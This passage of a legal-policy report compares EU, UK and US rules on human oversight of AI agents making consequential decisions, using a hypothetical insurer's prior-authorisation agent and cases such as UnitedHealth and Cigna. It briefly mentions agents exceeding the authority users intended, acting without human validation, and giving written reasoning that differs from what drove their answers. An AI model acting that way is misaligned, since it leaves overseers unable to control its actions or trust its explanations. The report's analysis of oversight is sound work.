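| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can take a case away from the agent or grant a scan that it refused |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt outgoing letters without losing the open cases |

Nothing in this list requires her to approve each letter. The fifth paragraph does contain a rule of that kind, but only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The EU's legislators chose not to require approval before action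 for most high-risk systems, so in most cases a human on the loop can be enough.

An agent that sends its own letters can weaken the oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because a refusal may reach the patient before the overseer can disregard it or stop the system. The overseer can reverse the refusal with a second letter, but the patient may have cancelled the appointment by then. A provider could hold every refusal for a day, which would give the overseer time to examine and override the doubtful ones without having to approve every refusal.

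An insurer that complies with Article 14 of the AI Act may still breach the GDPR. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, and the 2026 amendments restate this. Someone who watches a dashboard of 1,000 cases may provide the oversight Article 14 requires without taking part in the decision about the knee scan. That decision would still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the insurer would need one of that article's exceptions.

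### What the deployer must do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation using a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not mention their workload. "Support" could include enough time to do the job, but an insurer that gave one nurse a thousand cases to review could at least argue that it had complied.

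The deployer must also monitor the system. If the system appears to present a risk, the deployer must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months when it controls them. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. At the insurer, that duty might cover the records system that stores letters from other clinics as unreadable scans, where the mistake about the knee began.

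The organisation must tell people when it uses a system to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 also entitles them to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Neither provision gives them a right to speak to the overseer. For that, they would still have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR or on whatever appeal the insurance scheme offers.

### Whether the insurer's agent is high-risk

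A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its intended use appears in Annex III of the AI Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, migration and justice. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring that denies people a loan as examples.

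For life and health insurance, Annex III lists "risk assessment and pricing". That clearly covers an agent that sets the premium for someone with diabetes, but not obviously one that decides whether to approve a scan for an existing customer, since that involves neither pricing her policy nor assessing her as a risk. A private insurer's prior authorisation agent therefore seems to fall outside Articles 14 and 26, unless the insurer is acting for a public authority that provides healthcare. Yet a wrong refusal could harm the patient more than a wrong premium. Anthropic's usage policy, by contrast, names prior authorisation.

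Some systems on the Annex III list escape the high-risk rules through Article 6(3). The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence decisions. A system may qualify if it:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
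- does preparatory work for an assessment.

A provider might claim the exemption for preparatory work if its agent only collected physiotherapy records for a public scheme, although missing a letter at that stage can determine the result. The exemption would not apply if the agent profiled people, that is, automatically evaluated personal aspects such as their health. An agent that judged whether a patient had met the treatment criteria would probably be profiling them. A provider that uses the exemption must still record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, a duty that the 2026 amendments simplified but kept.

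A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because its classification depends on the use its provider intends. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents count as evidence of that intent. If a company sells an agent for shopping and email, the agent isn't high-risk merely because a customer could make it rank job applicants. If an employer does use it to rank applicants, Article 25 of the AI Act treats this as a change of intended purpose, and the employer takes on a provider's duties. These include managing the system's risks, writing its technical documentation and ensuring that people can oversee it. Few employers could meet these duties for an agent whose model belongs to someone else.

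The original vendor must then help the employer with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. It is unclear whether the vendors' current usage policies do that. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers use their models in hiring if a person reviews the result. An employer could argue that this permission shows the vendor intended the use, while the vendor could reply that it allowed the use but did not design the product for it.

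According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a compliance news site, the European Commission released draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in mid-May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, but did not say when it would finish them. The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, so an insurer has to apply its general rules.

### The new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The delay covers Articles 6, 14, 25 and 26.

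The regulation gives late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as the reasons. A provider that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding rules, so compliance is more expensive and less certain without them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, so providers still have no official standard for effective oversight.

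Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only given itself more time, and that the Act still requires too much of high-risk systems. A public health scheme that wants to use an agent has more time to comply, but will eventually have the same duties.

A provider that lawfully puts the first unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until the design changes significantly. This grace period suits a machine that stays the same for ten years better than an agent whose vendor replaces the underlying model every few months. Whether a new model counts as a significant design change could decide how long an agent stays outside the oversight rules.

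The amendments also weakened a duty that applies to every AI system. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems will still need competent, trained overseers under Article 26. But a private insurer whose AI system falls outside Annex III has only the weaker duty, so the AI Act does little to stop it from assigning reviewers to an agent they don't understand.

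### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts the regulators' idea into statute, but the Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement and could, for example, rule that approving an agent's drafts in batches does not.

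The larger change is that companies may automate more decisions. A British bank can now let an agent refuse loans by itself without showing that this is necessary for a contract or asking for explicit consent. The bank still needs a lawful reason for using the data, and it must tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. In effect, the UK now generally accepts human involvement after a decision as a substitute for human involvement before it.

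Decisions that use health data remain under tighter control. A health insurer would need the patient's explicit consent. Without it, the insurer would have to show that the decision was necessary for a contract or authorised by law, and also that the processing served a substantial public interest. This second route may be open in the UK, because some processing of health data for insurance can meet the public interest condition under the Data Protection Act 2018. A British health insurer could then automate refusals without consent, though patients could still demand human review afterwards.

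The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other relevant factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the system. If they routinely agree with it and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the ICO may treat the decisions as solely automated. The ICO set out to replace this guidance, written under the old Article 22, after the 2025 Act passed, but the new statutory test uses much the same idea.

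In January 2026, the ICO published a report on AI agents that sets out its early thinking and is not formal guidance. The ICO expects agents to increase the number of automated decisions as they take over more complex tasks. It holds that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they use handle personal data. On that view, an insurer could not answer a complaint by blaming the agent's choice of documents.

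The insurer's one-minute reviews would probably not meet the ICO's description of what a reviewer should do. A clinician who sees only the agent's summary has not considered all the available data, and after a few weeks her record would probably show that she almost always agreed with the agent. The insurer would then be taking solely automated decisions while believing that it had a human in the loop. It might not have told patients that they could ask for a person to intervene, because it thought one already had.

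## What US sector and state rules demand of the reviewer

Under EU and UK law, the test is whether a person took a meaningful part in a decision, and the company largely chooses who that person is. Many US rules specify the reviewer's profession. A Medicare plan must involve a licensed clinician before it refuses treatment as unnecessary, a brokerage must have a registered supervisor, and a lawyer must sign court filings for a client who has one. Some rules also list what the reviewer must consider. But the United States has no general equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, so a patient's protection depends on who insures her and where she lives.

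### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many of them choose a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs under federal rules. Before such a plan refuses care, wholly or partly, as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the decision. The reviewer must have a current licence, expertise suited to the service and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria, but need not share the specialty of the patient's doctor.

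The plan must also base its decision on the coverage criteria, the patient's medical history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers that they could use algorithms to assist with these decisions. An algorithm that bases decisions on a larger data set instead of the patient's own record would not comply. CMS proposed further rules on AI in November 2024 but left them out of the final version in April 2025.

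The clinician requirement applies equally to a refusal drafted by an agent and one drafted by a clerk with a checklist, because it doesn't mention automation. An insurer therefore can't avoid it by arguing about how much the software contributed.

If the hypothetical insurer runs a Medicare Advantage plan, a clinician must review the day's 150 refusals and 50 partial approvals before the letters go out, but not the 800 full approvals. The regulations set no minimum time for a review. But a clinician who spends only a minute on the agent's summary risks putting the plan in violation, because nobody has considered the letter from the second physiotherapy clinic, which is in the record. CMS would probably discover this only by auditing that file.

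The patient can also ask the plan to reconsider. A physician who took no part in the first refusal must then review the case, and if the plan still refuses, it must send the case to an independent outside reviewer. Since January 2026 plans have generally had seven days to answer a standard request for prior authorisation. A ten-minute review fits easily into that time, so the cost of clinicians is a bigger obstacle to careful review than the deadline.

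### State laws on health insurers

Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, an insurer's AI system may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that determination, and they must consider the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. A clinician who had seen only the agent's summary would struggle to show that they had considered these.

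The word "delay" matters for agents because they can hold up care without refusing it. If the insurer's agent finds only four weeks of physiotherapy, it might email the doctor for more records and put the request on hold instead of drafting a refusal. If the hold was over whether the patient needed the scan, the agent has arguably delayed her care on grounds of medical necessity, which a clinician should have decided. A hold because a page failed to upload is easier to defend.

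Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139* is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It expressly allows AI to assist with "expedited approvals". An insurer may not rely solely on an AI system's output to deny coverage based on medical necessity. A competent licensed professional must review and approve the denial, and the insurer must review the plan's terms of coverage. The insurer must also tell the state at which points it uses AI and what qualifications its reviewers have.

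Colorado's Act is less specific than California's about what the reviewer must read. It requires the insurer to ensure that the AI system bases its determination on the patient's clinical record, but it doesn't list the documents the clinician must consider, so she would have a better excuse for trusting the summary. However, the insurer must keep audit logs, which could show that the agent never opened the second clinic's letter.

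Neither state's law protects everyone who lives there. Federal rules largely displace state law for Medicare Advantage. Most American workers with employer health insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, and a federal statute, ERISA, generally exempts those plans from state insurance law. ERISA's regulations require these plans to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a refusal that involved medical judgment, but not when the plan makes the initial refusal.

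### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has also written rules on automated decision-making technology. They cover significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. A system falls under the rules only if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, sets out the three conditions for human involvement:

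- The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output.
- The reviewer must review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
- The reviewer must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rules don't apply to a business that meets all three conditions. Any other business must notify people beforehand and either let them opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools. California doesn't require a human in the loop, but a company can avoid these duties by having one. If a bank's loan officers approve an agent's refusals after glancing at a score, they fail the second condition, and the bank must give applicants notice and either an opt-out or an appeal, though it may not know this.

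The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) would have covered more than the final rules, including technology that substantially facilitated a human's decision, for instance by supplying a score that the person used as a key factor. According to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, critics feared that this could include spreadsheets and calculators, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution. Under the final text, a bank is outside the rules if its loan officer gives such a score great weight but also analyses the rest of the file. The EU Court of Justice might well treat that score as the decision, as it did with SCHUFA's.

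These regulations probably won't affect the insurer's refusals. Insurance is not on the list of covered decisions, and California's privacy statute largely exempts medical information that health privacy law already protects.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it to 30 June 2026 and repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, became law on 14 May 2026 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the earlier law's general duty of care and annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

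The new law gives people a right to human review after a bad outcome if an automated system "materially influenced" the decision, and it defines that review in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations and the main factors behind it.

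However, companies have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the law does not define. In draft rules from August, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) gives the example of an employer whose system picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview. If all 77 rejected applicants asked for a ten-minute review, the employer would need about 13 hours of staff time. A large company could hardly call that unreasonable, but it might make that argument if it had rejected 7,700 applicants.

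The August draft went further than the statute. Wherever feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. Management could not steer the reviewer, and the company had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The person affected could explain their objection and send new evidence, which would make the review something close to a hearing. The draft also barred automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. That would keep a second system's output from influencing the reviewer, but it might also stop the reviewer from using an agent to search a 600-page file for a missing letter.

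The attorney general replaced this draft on 6 October and must adopt final rules by 1 January. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the new version still demanded too much of reviewers. Crenshaw wrote that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision, but the statutory definition also includes the primary evidence and the ban on defaulting to the output. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

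Crenshaw's objection to another part of the October draft is more persuasive. The draft presumes that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the system's output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that this penalises accuracy, since a careful reviewer will often agree with a good system. But the company can rebut the presumption with evidence, including evidence that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Since the company holds that evidence, it seems fair to ask for it.

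Some of the statute's exclusions could matter for agents. The statute does not cover a tool used solely to summarise, organise, draft or route information for human review of administrative processing, so an agent that only gathers documents might be excluded. It also excludes general chat tools if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their usage policy prohibits such uses. OpenAI and Anthropic permit these uses with human review, so their current policies may not meet that condition.

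The insurer's scan refusals probably fall outside the law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as amended by the Senate on 6 May, treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms, and it largely exempts organisations covered by federal health privacy law. Under the amended bill, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before facing a lawsuit. The patient would have to rely on House Bill 26-1139 and her plan's appeals.

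### Hiring rules without a reviewer

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates, but they don't have to let anyone review a rejection.

New York City's rules cover a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore claim to be exempt because its recruiters' judgment counts for more than the score. The city has had trouble checking such claims. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewing the same companies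 found at least 17 potential cases.

Since January 2026, Illinois law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and has required them to tell workers about its use. The law doesn't require a human reviewer. An agent could reject every applicant for a job in Chicago on its own without breaking the law, provided that the employer gave notice and the results were not discriminatory.

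### Brokers and lenders

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission, requires firms to supervise their staff through registered principals, who must pass a qualifying exam. Its supervision rule, Rule 3110, lets a firm choose which correspondence to review based on risk. The firm must record who reviewed a message and when, and FINRA does not consider merely opening a message sufficient review. A principal may delegate some of the work but remains responsible for it.

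The review an agent's message needs depends on how many people receive it. A principal must generally approve a message before the agent sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. If the agent writes a separate email to each of ten clients, the firm can check a sample afterwards. A firm whose agent writes thousands of individual emails might technically avoid prior approval for most of them, but it would still have to show that its supervision was reasonable.

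In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that agents might act without human validation, exceed the authority their users intended, or take so many steps that a firm could not reconstruct the outcome. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, track what agents do and restrict their actions, but it did not say that a person must approve each action. FINRA's rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so the firm is responsible for an agent's bad trade.

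Federal law lets an AI agent decide a loan application without human involvement, as long as the lender can accurately explain a refusal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Giving accurate reasons may be difficult if the agent's written reasoning differs from what actually drove its answer.

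A specific reason gives the applicant something to dispute, but the Act doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider.

### Lawyers

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal civil case certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a proper basis. This duty long predates language models. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them.

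The duty can extend beyond the person who used the AI. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case over false citations. Only one of them had used ChatGPT. Another had signed the filings without checking the citations his colleague added, so his signature made him answerable for the error but did not help to catch it.

The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI says that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may therefore let an agent research and draft a whole brief, but she must read it before it is filed. She can't blame the software for errors, and a court may punish her personally as well as her firm, which gives her a more direct reason to read what she approves than most other reviewers have.

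### How the rules compare

| Rule | Trigger | Required reviewer | Required information | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage regulations | Full or partial refusal on medical necessity | Licensed professional with relevant expertise, beforehand | History, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes | Fines, suspended enrolment or loss of contract |
| California SB 1120 | Denial, delay or change of care on medical necessity | Licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | Provider's recommendation, history and individual circumstances | Regulatory penalties; wilful violations by health plans can be crimes |
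| Colorado HB 26-1139 (from 2027) | Denial on medical necessity using AI | Competent licensed professional, beforehand | Plan terms; the AI system must use the patient's record | None specific to the Act |
| California privacy regulations (from 2027) | Significant decision without human involvement | None beforehand; a person with authority if the business offers an appeal | Output and other relevant information, to count as human involvement | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional (2025 amounts) |
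| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 2027) | Adverse outcome that a system materially influenced | Trained person with authority, on request | Primary evidence and an explanation of the output | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring or promotion tool with decisive weight | None; an independent auditor tests the tool | Bias audit results | Up to $500 at first, then up to $1,500 |
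| FINRA Rule 3110 | Brokerage business | Registered principal or delegate | Depends on the activity and risk | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusal of credit | None | Specific principal reasons, for the applicant | Damages and regulatory action |
| Federal Rule 11 | Signed court filing | Lawyer who signs | Reasonable inquiry into facts and law | Court sanctions |

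The health insurance rules come closest to a true human-in-the-loop requirement for decisions about other people. They are also easier to apply to an agent than a rule about "automated decisions", because they apply to the refusal of coverage itself. However many steps the insurer's agent takes, a clinician must act before the refusal goes out.

### Federal attempts to override state law

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and it singled out Colorado's 2024 act. Elon Musk's xAI later sued to block that act, and the Justice Department intervened on the company's side. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the suit could also delay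 the narrower law replacing the act.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress would have to override the statute or a court would have to strike it down, and neither appears to have happened to the California and Colorado rules. On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still expected California's privacy regulations and Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 to apply from 1 January 2027. State insurance laws such as SB 1120 have some further protection because a 1945 federal statute leaves insurance regulation mainly to the states unless Congress specifically provides otherwise.

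### The suits against UnitedHealth and Cigna

Regulators enforce most of these health insurance rules, but patients have also gone to court. In November 2023 the families of two deceased Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They alleged that the company cut off payment for nursing care too soon by using nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. According to the complaint, the company pressed its staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction. UnitedHealth replied that the tool helped to plan care and that physicians made the coverage decisions.

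In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that its clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court could examine whether the company had kept that promise without deciding whether Medicare should have covered the care. This gives patients a way to sue, but an insurer could try to prevent such suits by promising less in future contracts, though it would still have to follow the federal rule on clinician review.

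The Cigna case, brought in California in July 2023, is closer to pure rubber-stamping because doctors did sign the denials. Cigna's software, PxDx, flagged claims in which the treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses. Its doctors rejected the flagged claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the news organisation ProPublica. Cigna says the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and doesn't prevent anyone from receiving care, because the reviews take place after treatment.

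In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed. The patients' health plans left decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. The judge accepted that Cigna might have violated those terms if an algorithm had in effect made the decisions, even with a doctor's name on the denials.

Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true. Neither court found that the reviews were a sham or said how long a proper review takes, and neither case appears to have reached a final judgment. But a lawsuit that survives this stage usually moves to discovery, where the plaintiffs can demand internal records. If the patient with the knee injury sued her insurer, her lawyers could ask how long the clinician had the file open, whether the clinician viewed the scanned letter, and how often the clinician had overruled the agent that year.

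## The case for keeping a person in every consequential decision

The patients suing UnitedHealth and Cigna are relying on promises in their plans that clinicians would make the decisions. Many data protection authorities, civil rights groups and legal scholars think people should have that protection whatever their contracts say.

In December 2024, the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group published a joint letter to the technology secretary objecting to "life changing decisions made solely by machines". Amnesty International UK and two health campaigns, Medact and Keep Our NHS Public, signed it. The signatories opposed the looser UK rules on automated decisions that Parliament passed the following year. Privacy regulators from many countries also called for meaningful human oversight in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving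 AI systems* (2025), though the US Federal Trade Commission abstained.

Few of these bodies want a person to approve every consequential decision in advance. The regulators accept that this may not be feasible at high volume, and suggest that organisations could check samples instead. But the arguments for human involvement could support requiring approval for every consequential decision, and some of them don't depend on reviewers being good at finding mistakes. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons a legislature might have for requiring a person, and point out that it might want one even if the system performs worse as a result.

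### Facts the system was never given

An automated system's data may leave out something important about a case. A reviewer who knows the missing fact, or can find it out, can correct the decision if she has the power to act on it. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a treatment assuming that doctors can give a blood transfusion. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust it.

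In *A Right to a Human Decision*, a sceptical study of such a right, Huq (2020) retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. It took one conscientious person looking into the result to discover the error.

Suppose the insurer's patient had stopped physiotherapy after four weeks because the exercises made her knee lock, and nobody had written this down. A clinician could find this out by phoning her, but not by reading the file the agent used. The Global Privacy Assembly therefore suggests letting overseers question the affected person where appropriate.

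The argument was stronger against older software. Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* contrasts professional judgment with technologies that "apply set rules or conduct statistical analysis". That description doesn't fit an agent that can read a doctor's letter, notice a mention of a locking knee and email to ask for details. The insurer could get many missing facts by telling its agent to ask for them. A person would still be useful for facts that the agent doesn't think to ask about, or that a patient would tell only another person.

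Public Law Project, a British legal charity, calls the human in the loop a safety net but "not a panacea". Michigan's experience fits that description. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and seize their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. An error rate of 44% is still terrible, and because the two figures cover different cases, human review may not explain the whole gap.

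### A hearing before someone open to persuasion

Another argument comes from due process, the legal tradition that lets people respond before the state takes something from them. It holds that anyone facing a serious decision should be able to give their side, which is pointless unless the listener is open to persuasion and can change the result. The argument also assumes that software can't listen that way. The law professor Frank Pasquale defended this view in a 2019 piece for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews. He wrote that bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead to "someone who can understand and experience, on a visceral level", what a prison stay or a loss of benefits would mean.

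In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy those who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment, which a program cannot be. They think this role-reversibility matters even if human judges are no more accurate than programs. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that a humane legal system needs mercy and that nobody can automate it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023) that role-reversibility is only a means to further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways.

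This debate is about courts and applies only partly to the insurer. A clinician there could one day be the patient asking for a scan. But she can show mercy only if the coverage criteria let her approve a scan after four weeks of physiotherapy because the patient is in pain. If they don't, she can listen sympathetically but has to refuse.

The argument also leaves open when the hearing should take place. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose a right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions after they are made. Open Rights Group complains in its *Letter to Peter Kyle* that relying on challenges leaves individuals to scrutinise decisions and assert their rights. The Global Privacy Assembly also doubts that oversight is meaningful if people can get help only after a decision has affected them.

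Reading the file beforehand doesn't give the patient a hearing either, so to meet both concerns the insurer would have to contact the patient before refusing. Ten-minute calls from a clinician for each of the day's 150 refusals and 50 partial approvals would double the 33 hours already spent reviewing the files.

A listener who is open to persuasion may also respond to a patient's accent or confidence. Human decision-makers are inconsistent and biased, and critics say that a right to a human decision could protect bad decisions. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes after residents pressured the city in 2018. The city returned to human judgment, which found far fewer. He concludes that none of the justifications he considers, including accuracy and participation, supports a general right to a human decision. He would usually prefer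 a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision".

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which those who want to replace flawed humans with machines overlook. Flint's mistake was about water pipes, so it is stronger evidence against human accuracy than against hearings, which let people give their side of the story.

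Bias is still a serious worry. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The insurer could limit the damage by allowing reviewers only to turn refusals into approvals. No patient would then be worse off for having a human reviewer, although some might still get more sympathy than others.

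### Responsibility and power over the outcome

If a decision wrongly harms someone, somebody should be held responsible, and it is fair to blame only a person who could have changed the outcome. Software can't be held responsible, because it can't feel regret or suffer a punishment. Pasquale cites a warning by Joanna Bryson and two colleagues that companies could use "robots as liability shields". Human-in-the-loop rules are meant to prevent this by requiring a person with power over each decision.

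A person without real power over a system can also shield the people who developed or deployed it from blame. Crootof and colleagues describe the USS John McCain, a destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system allowed steering control to pass between stations with only a tiny notice on the screen, and the helmsmen didn't realise that the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody who had developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences.

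Reviewers may also have the power to overrule a system but face pressure not to use it. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare debt notices between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that many approved them without proper review because management set volume targets. In Poland, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into categories that determined their support, some local managers discouraged or forbade advisers from overriding it.

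The Global Privacy Assembly says the organisation always remains accountable and should judge overseers on their diligence, not on how the decision turned out. This is fairer to reviewers, but it weakens the case for having one in every decision. If the insurer must answer for each refusal anyway, it may be enough to have an executive who controls the agent and the staffing and can shut the system down. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends giving operators similar "stop-the-line" authority, with protection from reprisals.

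A defender of individual review can reply that the executive wouldn't know why this patient was refused a scan. A clinician who had examined the case could explain her reasons and admit a mistake. If she had approved the draft without examining the case, she would know little more than the executive.

### Review as a brake on careless automation

Software makes decisions so cheaply that an organisation may automate them before it has software that works properly. Compulsory human review adds a cost that rises with the number of decisions, which should make managers more careful about what they automate. Crootof and colleagues call this the reviewer's "friction" role.

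If a faulty update doubled the insurer's refusals and partial approvals from 200 to 400 a day, ten-minute reviews would take 67 hours a day instead of 33, and the insurer would probably notice the extra work before a regulator noticed the refusals. If clinicians also had to overrule many of the drafts, that would be a reason to withdraw the agent. The EDPS says in its checklist that an organisation should not put into production a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly.

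But friction also delays decisions people are waiting for. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on an Australian public law blog, discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time needed to rule on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would draft each ruling from the hearing transcript and the evidence, and at least one human referee would review it. A faster ruling could matter a great deal to someone who can't pay the rent. In a statement carried by WiredGov, the trade association techUK also argued that automation gave staff more time to help veterans, although it accepted that people needed a right to human review of significant decisions.

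Nevada's plan keeps a person in the loop but may remove most of the friction. A referee who agrees with the draft only has to sign it, while disagreeing means revising it and having the agency investigate the discrepancy. This gives a busy referee a reason to agree.

How long people wait depends largely on staffing. The insurer needs just over four clinicians to review 200 cases a day. If it hires two, they can review 96, and the backlog grows by 104 cases a day. After ten working days, 1,040 patients are waiting, even though each review takes only ten minutes. If full approvals went out automatically, most patients wouldn't have to wait, but a patient whose refusal was drafted in error still would. Anyone who defends human review therefore has to insist on enough reviewers as well as careful ones.

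### How agents wear down the people overseeing them

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more control people hand over to an agent, the more risk they face. In an August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues still regard human oversight as essential, but argue that the way companies design and deploy agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

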